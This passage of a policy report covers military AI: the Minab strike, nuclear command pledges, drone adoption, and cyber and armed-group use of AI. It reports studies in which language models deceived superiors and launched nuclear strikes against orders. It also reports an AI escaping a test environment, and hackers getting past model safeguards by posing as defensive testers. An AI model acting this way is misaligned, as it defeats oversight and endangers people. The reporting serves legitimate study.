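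An analyst had noticed the change years before the war and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military chose its targets, so the note never reached commanders. Bloomberg reported this, according to *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), a report for Russian state media. The UN mission also cites civil society organisations that considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation.

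American forces used Maven in the opening bombardment, but its role in the Minab strike remains unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials reply that Maven does not select targets independently, that commanders decide on strikes, and that the software cannot correct the military's authoritative databases.

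Both accounts could be true. A program may recommend a site because the database lists it as military, and an officer may approve it for the same reason. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The public record does not show who made the decision, what they saw or how long they looked. Other press reports allege that the military ignored warnings and relied too much on AI.

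AI may have made little difference to the Minab error. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because databases still listed it at an old address, and no AI was involved. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Minab error was of the same kind, and a slower process run entirely by people might have made it too. But software lets an army act on far more records in a day, which leaves less time to recheck each one.

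The American government has never directly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and on 9 March he suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, though no official offered evidence for this. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that something had hit the school site. In May, Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

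The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it has not released the results. CNN reported that the Pentagon also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN findings.

The military did change its procedures. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Officers must also recheck planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. These changes come close to the rule described above, but the United States adopted them alone and can drop them without telling anyone.

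### Who has promised human control of nuclear weapons

Most public commitments on nuclear command amount to a promise that a human will decide. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress then made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear order.

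Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither the three-power pledge nor the Lima statement. None of these commitments is a treaty. The State Department's declaration of February 2023 included a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but the revised version other states endorsed that November did not.

The three-power pledge is also worded more broadly. It extends to "informing" a decision, and so to the sensors and analysis that come before it, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to respond and only an AI system's assessment to go on would still be making the decision, so the Lima statement would not rule this out.

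In 1983 Soviet warning computers reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Neither commitment specifies how much time or independent information a person in his position should have. They also don't define "control", or settle whether a government could authorise in advance a system that retaliates automatically if the country's leaders are dead.

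Leaders can easily promise to keep a power they have no wish to give up, and in this respect the pledges resemble the ban on weapons on the moon. The pledges may still be worth having, because a government that feared a surprise attack might one day be tempted to automate its response, and its own officials could then cite the pledge to argue against doing so.

A more demanding rule would cover warning as well as launch. The United States normally seeks confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, typically satellites and radar, before treating a missile attack as real. Nuclear-armed states could promise never to launch on a warning that only one AI system had interpreted. Other states could not inspect the software to check this promise, but each nuclear-armed state has its own reasons to keep it.

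### Language models in simulated crises

Defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect armies to add the companies' most capable models to their command software. Several research groups have tested how language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave in an international crisis.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model played the leaders of eight fictional countries. Every turn, each country chose from a menu of actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers scored every action by how much it escalated the conflict.

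According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary of the results, all five models tested escalated by a statistically significant amount at the start, and some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date. *Nuclear Deployed* (Rongwu Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 newer models in 14,400 simulations where a model's assigned task conflicted with avoiding harm. Some models took catastrophic actions and then deceived their superiors about them, without being instructed to do either. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. In some runs, a model launched a nuclear strike after its superior had forbidden it.

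In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw.

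These results are not reliable forecasts, partly because they come from only twenty-one games. The researchers also chose the available actions and how to score them, and listing a nuclear strike as an option can prompt a model to choose it. Models learn from novels, war games and strategic theory, in which crises escalate more often than they do in real life, and they may treat the exercise as a game.

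It is hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive without comparing it with human players. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses broadly matched the experts', but differed on particular choices and varied with the instructions the models received.

No government has proposed letting a chatbot launch missiles, so the studies are mainly relevant to the use of models as advisers. If a staff officer asks a model for options, its answer may be biased towards escalation in ways that are hard to predict, and it will be written in fluent, confident prose. Xu and colleagues also observed disobedience, which means that an instruction not to launch is a weak safeguard if the model has the technical means to do it. Human control therefore has to come from how engineers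 build the system.

### Cyber operations

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that hackers had used its coding tool against about thirty companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The company attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The hackers had got the model to cooperate by presenting the attacks as defensive security tests.

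Cyber attack and defence both begin with finding flaws in software, so a ban on AI that can find flaws would also take it away from the people who repair them. A numerical limit wouldn't work either, because anyone who has a program can copy it in seconds. States also can't declare their cyber weapons as they once declared missiles, because an attack that relies on an unknown flaw stops working once the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it.

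Governments have already tried to restrict hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers protested that the wording could stop them from reporting software flaws across borders, and in 2017 the group exempted that work.

Most proposals therefore protect certain targets, whatever tool the attacker uses. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included the United States, Russia and China agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack computer emergency response teams. Such a rule is much clearer than a limit on code because it is easy to tell when a power station stops working.

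However, a clear rule did not ensure restraint. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norm is voluntary, and it covers damage but does not clearly cover intruders who wait inside a network for a future war. Nuclear command systems would be the most valuable addition to the protected list, because an intrusion there could frighten a government into launching.

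Data centres that train AI are harder to protect by agreement because some strategists want to keep them under threat. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance in AI. A promise to leave data centres alone would remove the threat this deterrence depends on.

Other proposals deal with accidents. The NotPetya malware of 2017 targeted Ukraine but spread around the world and crippled the shipping company Maersk. An AI agent that chooses its own route through networks could also reach systems its operators never meant it to enter. Under an incident-notification rule, the state responsible would warn the others and help to stop the damage. Giving such a warning would mean admitting to a secret operation, so governments would be more likely to report a failed test or an attack by criminals on their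 territory.

A hotline requires less of governments, because they can use it to ask a question without admitting anything. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election.

### What confidence-building measures can do

Hotlines and notifications are confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They present confidence-building measures as an option for states in the meantime. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed such a measure, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, with rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near those of other countries.

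Critics object that these measures limit nothing, and that a government could cite a hotline to justify delaying real limits. The measures also tend to fail when a state acts deliberately. In February 2022 Ukraine used a European agreement on military transparency to ask Russia about the troops on Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. A year later, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

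These cases show that a hotline won't stop a government that wants a war or doesn't want to talk. Such measures are for governments that do not want to fight but may misread each other, for example after a false missile warning or when a cyber agent runs out of control. A cap on the number of weapons would do little about either danger. Exchanging definitions and accident reports can also help states prepare to negotiate limits, because they will better understand what they would be limiting.

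The measures help least with targeting software. The officers who approved the Minab strike apparently relied on an inaccurate record rather than misreading a rival's intentions. A promise to publish investigations of strikes that kill civilians would be more useful for such cases, but the United States has not published its investigation of the Minab strike.

A notification has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before they established that it was heading away from Russia. States that agree to notify each other about AI systems would also need to settle who passes the notice on, how quickly, and whether it goes into the software that analyses alarms.

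## What leads armed forces to use AI weapons in large numbers

Armies test many weapons that they never use widely. An AI weapon is deployed at scale only if it meets a military need, such as getting past radio jamming, reacting faster than a person can or making up for a shortage of soldiers. It also has to work in combat. Factories have to produce it in quantity at a price the army can afford, the army has to train people and form units around it, and the law and the government have to permit its use. The war in Ukraine is the best-documented case because both armies built most of their drone forces during the war.

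### Adoption capacity and general-purpose technologies

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out his influential adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, whether an armed force adopts an innovation depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. The money required depends on the unit price and on whether civilian buyers share the development cost. Organisational change means retraining officers, creating new careers and taking status away from an established branch. Horowitz judges an armed force's capacity for such change by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is.

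Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation. The British navy pioneered them in the First World War but long treated them as support for its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to use them as a striking force. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required less reorganisation. Horowitz expects expensive innovations to remain limited to rich states. Innovations that require major reorganisation favour young or flexible organisations, so they can shift the balance of power.

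Small drones are cheap, and most of their parts come from consumer electronics. A brigade that already has drone pilots can add AI guidance with little reorganisation, but an army without drone units has to create them first. The theory is less useful for explaining demand, because even a flexible army has little reason to pay for protection against jamming it does not face.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology such as AI by spreading it widely, even if others invented it, and that spreading it requires many ordinary engineers. He and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), with electricity as their main case. They expect a general-purpose technology to change armed forces broadly but slowly, and to favour states with strong civilian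 industry.

The part about industry fits the war in Ukraine well. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a widely used Ukrainian guidance module, previously sold pet cameras. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found that Russian AI works best in companies with both civilian and military customers, because these companies have more varied data and can test their software in daily use.

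The claim that adoption is slow fits less well, since small drones took over much of the fighting within about three years. But a narrow use of AI can spread in months even if an army takes decades to rebuild its planning, supply and command around the technology.

### Why jamming made guidance valuable

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually a quadcopter with an explosive charge, whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. The video and steering commands normally travel by radio. Jammers drown out the signal, and a drone that descends behind a hill or a row of trees may lose it even without jamming. Both problems tend to be worst near the target, so an otherwise successful flight can fail in its last few hundred metres.

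The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, a small onboard computer, takes over at that point. A drone that carries it is hard to classify under the Geneva definition. Once the pilot has selected a target, the software tracks it in the video and steers the drone into it over roughly the last 500 metres. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a cruise mode also keeps a jammed drone on course until the pilot regains control. DroneXL (2026) describes a newer drone from the company that can lock on from 1,000 metres, even to a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, though a person still has to find the target.

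Armed forces can counter jamming with fibre-optic cable as well as with AI. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, recounts how a Ukrainian radio specialist identified Russian FPV drones steered through a fibre-optic cable in March 2024. Ukrainians copied them a week later. The cable is immune to jamming, but its spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and it snags on trees. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gives a much lower share for Ukrainian drones as a whole, 32 percent, without clear sourcing. Jamming created demand for drones that work without radio, and much of the army met that demand with fibre-optic cable before it turned to AI.

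However, a cable does not solve a shortage of pilots. A developer for the National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. A Russian unit called Rubicon hunts pilots near the front, and autonomy would also let them work farther away.

Speed matters most in air defence. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at Ukrainian cities in a night, and an interceptor has seconds to correct its course. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that in one combat trial an AI interceptor automated 95 percent of the work between launch and the destruction of a Shahed (Euromaidan Press, *One click from operator*).

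### Price, output and hit rates in 2026

Manufacturers and the Ukrainian government supply most of the figures on Ukraine's use of AI weapons, and both have reasons to present them favourably. In August 2026 the defence ministry said that Ukrainian forces used more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision and that about 200 companies made AI-enabled drones. ArmyInform's *Smart Weapons* (2026) reports that the ministry aimed to put machine vision on every drone the troops use.

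The ministry did not say what share already had it. The website PrometheusRoot, citing Bondar's research, gives a 2024 figure of about 10,000 AI-enabled drones out of nearly 2 million, or half a percent. The share has clearly grown since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025. In 2026 the guidance spread to fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. In September 2025 Azhnyuk expected most front-line drones to have such guidance within six to nine months, but no public figure confirms that they did.

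The best evidence of large-scale use is for the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) relies on a single unnamed defence source, but its claim is specific. Two of the other figures below come from an interview in Breaking Defense (2025) and an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026).

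| Measure | Reported figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an FPV drone with TFL-1 | $480 | State marketplace listing, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| Extra cost of the module | 10 to 20 percent | The maker, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| Hit rate with the module | About 80 percent | Ukraine's Arms Monitor, apparently from the maker |
| Improvement in success rate | Two to four times | The maker, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
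| Drones needed per target | One or two with AI guidance, eight or nine without | Breaking Defense, on Bondar's research |
| FPV drones made in 2025 | 4.5 million | Molloy |
| Drones expected in 2026 | 10 million | President Zelensky, in Ferguson |
| Hornets used in three months to September 2026 | More than 10,000, most with AI guidance | Unnamed source, in Rozouvan |

The hit rates are the least reliable of these numbers. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that early publicity for TFL-1 featured ten trial launches, all of which hit. A drone that hits three times out of four would still hit with all ten launches in about one of every 18 such trials, and a trial leaves out much of what goes wrong in battle.

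Figures for 2025 allow a rough check on the success rate without AI. Fedorov counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). Molloy puts consumption at more than 200,000 drones a month, or at least 2.4 million over the year. That is about one successful strike for every three drones. The rate for single-use FPV drones was probably lower, because the count includes bombers that each fly many missions.

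### The cost of a hit

If a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, each hit costs *c*/*p* on average, because an army needs an average of 1/*p* drones to score one. With figures chosen only for illustration, a $500 drone that hits 20 percent of the time costs $2,500 per hit. If a $100 module raises the hit rate to 50 percent, the cost per hit falls to $600/0.5, or $1,200. The module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate above 24 percent, because $600/0.24 is $2,500.

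More generally, the hit rate must rise by a larger percentage than the price. A module that makes the drone 20 percent more expensive must raise the hit rate by more than a fifth, which in this example means from 20 percent to above 24 percent.

The reported figures give a similar result. A $480 drone that hits 80 percent of the time costs $600 per hit. Without the module, the same drone would cost about $420. If the module multiplies the hit rate by two to four, as its maker says, the plain drone would hit 20 to 40 percent of the time and cost between $1,050 and $2,100 per hit. The saving is larger with Bondar's figures, since the eight or nine plain drones needed per target cost roughly $3,400 to $3,800, while one or two guided drones cost $480 to $960. The module would still be worth buying even if the makers were exaggerating a good deal.

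The advantage depends on jamming, though. If the $500 drone faces little interference and already hits 60 percent of the time, the module has to raise the rate above 72 percent to lower the cost per hit. At 70 percent, the cost per hit rises from $833 to $857, and the army would do better to buy more plain drones.

A shortage of pilots, by contrast, gives an army a stronger case for AI than the drone's price alone would. If the crew's time and exposure to danger are valued at $500 per launch, a hit costs $5,000 with the plain drone and $2,200 with the guided one. The hit rate at which the guidance module pays for itself falls from 24 to 22 percent. None of these figures includes the harm from hitting the wrong target.

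### Performance in the field

Guiding a drone over the last 500 metres to a target is easier than finding the target. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington explains that machine learning is easier to put on drones when developers train it for specific, predictable tasks that need little processing power or memory. A model that only has to track one selected object can run on a cheap computer. Searching a landscape takes better cameras and more computing, which add cost and weight to a single-use drone.

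Searching also fails more often. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes a developer who says that trees confuse the algorithms, which can also mistake glints on puddles for vehicles, so operators have to check automatic locks. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained it on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. The enemy can also disguise targets. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bomber bases in 2025, the Russians repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them so that the aircraft would no longer match the images a drone carried.

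The Strategist reports a claim that AI detects about 70 percent of enemy hardware, in 2.2 seconds on average. It also reports that some targeting systems that manufacturers rushed to the front did not prove effective. Azhnyuk wants standard benchmarks for comparing products under battlefield conditions. Without them, brigades lose drones finding out which claims are true.

But the software is improving. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), Ukraine tested drones in September 2026 that detect and strike moving ground targets by themselves. Systems from six of seven companies passed, and the testers recommended them for purchase.

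### Units, training and permission

Ukraine had to reorganise its forces before it could use millions of drones. Molloy describes how an army with no formal specialism for drone operators created separate trades for particular types of drone, put drone companies inside its brigades and founded a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Units also earn points for strikes and spend them on equipment in a state online marketplace. This gives manufacturers quick feedback from the soldiers who use their products, and gives those soldiers a say in what the state buys. Ukraine also has a lot of data for training software. By 2024 it had collected 228 years' worth of drone video, according to Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*.

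Permission is partly administrative. A Ukrainian drone needs official codification, a kind of registration, before the state can buy it in bulk. Without codification, a manufacturer with an excellent drone may sell a few hundred to volunteers but will not supply an army. One model with TFL-1 was codified in April 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*).

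Russia took a different route to mass production. Civilian engineers and volunteers built early versions of the Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone, and the state paid to produce it in large numbers once the design had worked in combat. Private drone schools added new models to their courses faster than army schools could, and passed operators' complaints to the engineers. The Kronshtadt company, by contrast, promoted large drones with AI assistance and coordinated swarms from 2021. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down its Orion drone, and technicians who examined the wreckage found no computer capable of running advanced AI. Bondar uses the company to warn against treating exhibition claims as evidence of military capability.

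Bondar also concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Ukrainian technicians found that the V2U drone carries enough computing power for AI but none of the radio parts an operator would need to control it. However, Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, who said that weapons that handle the whole process from search to strike do not exist yet. The missing radio is good evidence that nobody steers the V2U in flight, but it doesn't show how well the drone chooses its targets. Bondar's case that it selects them independently rests partly on observations of its behavior. Even if the V2U is fully autonomous, the evidence concerns one model in unknown numbers, so it doesn't show deployment at scale.

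Russian law is unlikely to prevent large-scale use of AI weapons. A draft law on AI that the government published in March 2026 exempts defence and security. Bondar reports that Russia has kept refining its use of the V2U drone despite civilian casualties. Sanctions have not prevented production either. Bondar's study identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and most of these were ordinary commercial electronics.

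### American, Chinese and Israeli programmes

The clearest example of a missed target is Replicator, a US programme that the Pentagon announced in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, that others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture, and that the military struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from different companies. The Pentagon had plenty of money and its leaders supported the programme, so a lack of permission does not explain the shortfall.

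In December 2025 it published another plan, for 300,000 drones by 2027. Ferguson calculates that this is about a twentieth of Ukrainian production. He blames a defence establishment built around expensive crewed ships and aircraft, which is close to what Horowitz's theory would predict for an old and successful organisation. American forces did adopt targeting software widely, as the war with Iran showed, but that software fits into existing headquarters and does not threaten to replace ships or squadrons.

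China, by contrast, can make drones in large numbers but has little combat experience. Ferguson expects its manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, and Chinese companies have flown more than 30,000 at once in light shows. But those shows are choreographed and face no jamming. China has not fought a war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own, and its commanders have had no chance to discover which systems fail in combat.

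Simmons-Edler and colleagues list AI-enabled systems by country and status, using public data from 2019 to 2024. The three Chinese entries had reached only the demonstration stage, while the four Russian entries and the one Ukrainian entry were in use. The list is a selection of examples, and China publishes little about its forces, so it can't establish how far China has got. But it fits the view that production capacity alone doesn't lead to use.

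Israel has used AI most heavily to generate targets, through Lavender and other programs. Price was hardly an obstacle to spreading this software. In earlier campaigns the Israeli air force had run short of targets before the fighting ended, and in 2019 the army set up a directorate to find more with AI. Conscription also supplies the army's intelligence units with programmers. By the time the Gaza war began in 2023, Israel had both the need and the organisation, and its government was willing to approve strikes on a much larger scale. Ferguson thinks Israel has since fallen behind in drones, which would mean an army can lead in one military use of AI and lag in another.

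### Whether competition makes deployment inevitable

Ferguson argues that all major armies will end up relying on AI weapons. A weapon without a crew can be smaller, faster, cheaper and expendable. People can't react quickly enough to an attack by 10,000 drones, and no staff could manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day without AI. A state that held back from using them would need to trust its rivals to do the same, and he considers reliable verification nearly impossible. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that uncertainty intensifies the arms race. Governments that don't know how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate them, because falling behind seems the worse mistake.

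The war in Ukraine is good evidence for this, because each army has copied the other's successes within weeks. Some Ukrainian military experts fear that international rules on AI would bind their side but not Russia. The Fourth Law, a company that hopes to export, disagrees. It told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that such rules raise testing standards and make it easier to work with partners, though a company in its position has its own reasons to welcome common standards.

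Competition compels an army to use a weapon only if the army is better off using it whatever the enemy does. That is true of a guidance module where jamming is heavy, because it saves money and pilots even if the enemy never buys one. It was not true of poison gas in the Second World War, because each side could expect retaliation in kind. An autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers across a front line is closer to the guidance module, unless it often hits friendly troops. Drones that attack people in cities are closer to gas, because each side could retaliate against the other's cities.

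Armed forces have also held back from autonomous weapons when they felt less pressure to use them. In the early 1990s the US Navy withdrew a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for ships beyond the horizon. Officers had worried that it would hit a neutral vessel, and the Soviet fleet it was meant to attack was no longer much of a threat. Britain's Brimstone missile could find tanks by itself with radar, but the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to direct it. The Royal Air Force therefore bought a version with an added laser seeker, which lets someone mark the target. The Taliban had no tank columns and hardly any jammers, so Britain lost little by insisting on human control.

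It is harder to say whether Ukraine is showing restraint. Its pilots still choose most targets, and one of Molloy's interviewees cites substantial legal barriers to letting drones do so. But the software for choosing targets has been unreliable, so an army with no legal or moral concerns might have made the same choice. The systems that passed the tests in September 2026 will make restraint easier to judge, because commanders may soon have drones that find targets well enough to be worth using.

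Companies can also refuse to allow some military uses of their AI. Anthropic came into conflict with the Pentagon because it would not remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Such refusals matter most for uses that need the most capable models. They have little effect on drones that need only a small vision model and a cheap computer. They also do not prevent Russian developers from building military applications on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, which anyone can download.

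## How armed groups and criminals obtain and use AI

Armed groups and criminals have no defence budget, and few have anything like an arms factory. They can't join arms control treaties. The law of armed conflict binds organised groups fighting a war, but no ministry tests their weapons or reviews their legality.

In some ways, armed groups can adopt AI more easily than states can. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists the work needed to adapt a civilian AI model for military use: researching the specific use, combining the model with hardware, testing it, and making it work with existing defence systems. An armed group has few existing systems, and it can skip most of the testing if it accepts more failures.

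According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons*, the drones an armed group acquires seem to depend on its outside support, the territory it controls (especially transport routes) and its members' technical knowledge. A sponsor can send instructors and parts that aren't sold in shops. Territory provides a secure place for a workshop and a road for bringing in supplies. A group that moves camp every week can fly a shop-bought quadcopter, but it can't easily run a test range or collect thousands of images to train software.

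### Armed groups with drones

The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, is one of the best-documented cases. In September 2023, JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, used a quadcopter to drop two improvised bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026, JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED published in the Reuters investigation *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Adding attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, and its predecessors brings the total for four West African countries to 235.

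The FLA's spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians, who wanted to hurt the Russian forces in Mali, gave its fighters a 30-day course outside the country in 2023. The group first used attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups. The FLA and JNIM captured the town of Kidal together in April 2026. In September, CNN reported that about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the FLA.

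Analysts disagree about how much the drones matter. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) finds that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage. *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (allAfrica, 2026) is more sceptical about the Ukrainian contribution, arguing that fifteen specialists can't improve the training of a whole force or change the character of the fighting.

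There is little sign of AI in any of this. Corey-Boulet and colleagues trace the spread of first-person-view drone technology from Ukraine to Mali. Remote pilots fly these drones, although the description of a quadcopter that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle sounds like automatic guidance. Lawfare reports that the FLA has also acquired fibre-optic drones, which resist jamming without AI and still need a pilot.

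In Sudan, both main parties to the war have used drones to gain ground and have caused massive civilian casualties, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*. One of them, the Rapid Support Forces, is a paramilitary group that broke with the army in 2023. By most accounts, it carried out the September 2025 drone strike that killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher. The group has long-range drones that the Sahelian groups lack. The United Arab Emirates denies arming it, but UN experts have found the allegations credible. Some long-range attack drones fly automatically to coordinates that a person entered before launch, but they don't recognise anything on the ground.

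Resistance groups in Myanmar built drones from hobby and 3D-printed parts, and in late 2023 used them to help overrun army posts. The army then bought jammers and drones, many of them Chinese, and by 2025 the resistance had lost much of its early advantage. The groups now have much the same reason as Ukraine to want AI guidance, but they lack a comparable industry or foreign supply.

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, are far better equipped. They seized large quantities of weapons from the Yemeni military and added Iranian support and Chinese components, according to *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis' Missile and Drone Arsenal* (Abdelrahman, 2026). *Houthis experiment with 'weapons no other armed group possesses'* (Stickings, 2026) cites experts who say the group now does its own weapons research with materials from Iran.

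*Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons* (Harisi, 2026) describes projects that included a proposed hypersonic glide vehicle, a manoeuvring missile that normally only the most advanced militaries have. The AI helped with engineering rather than with steering a weapon or choosing its target in flight. The glide vehicle was only a proposal, and a working one would need heat-resistant materials and many test flights. Help with simpler rockets and drones may matter more, because expertise is one of the things armed groups lack. Investigators would also struggle to detect such help, since a drone's wreckage doesn't reveal who or what helped to design it.

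### Criminal organisations

Criminals mostly use drones in much the same way as the Sahelian groups. In October 2025 drones dropped explosives on a state prosecutors' building in Tijuana, Mexico. Later that month, police in Rio de Janeiro said that the Comando Vermelho gang had used drones to drop bombs on officers during a raid. Ordinary remote control would have been enough for both attacks.

In July 2025 the Colombian navy seized an uncrewed semi-submersible boat that it linked to the Gulf Clan, a drug-trafficking group. The boat carried no drugs and was apparently on a trial run. It had a Starlink satellite antenna that lets someone steer it from far away, so there is no crew for the navy to arrest and question. Autonomous navigation software would help if the satellite link failed, but the boat could make the voyage without that software.

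A gang usually needs to carry out only a few attacks, on places it already knows, so it has little reason to pay for target recognition. Fraud is different because the profit grows with the number of victims. Scam centres in South-East Asia use language models to write to people in languages their workers don't speak, and they use face-swapping software on video calls. Although this fraud is outside arms control, it suggests that criminals adopt AI quickly when they can use a finished product and mistakes do them little harm.

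### AI-assisted cyber attacks

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The tool carried out much of the operation rather than only giving advice. It helped to break into networks, selected which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, which in some cases was more than $500,000.

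The most autonomous intrusions so far did not originate with armed groups or criminals. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three: the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025, the July 2026 incident in which AI escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and attacks by suspected Chinese actors on government organisations in an Asian country, reported by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming readers. Even if its account is right, none of the three incidents shows what a criminal gang can do with its own resources.

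The evidence about open-weight models comes mostly from tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI can build a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, without human help. Simple tricks defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI.

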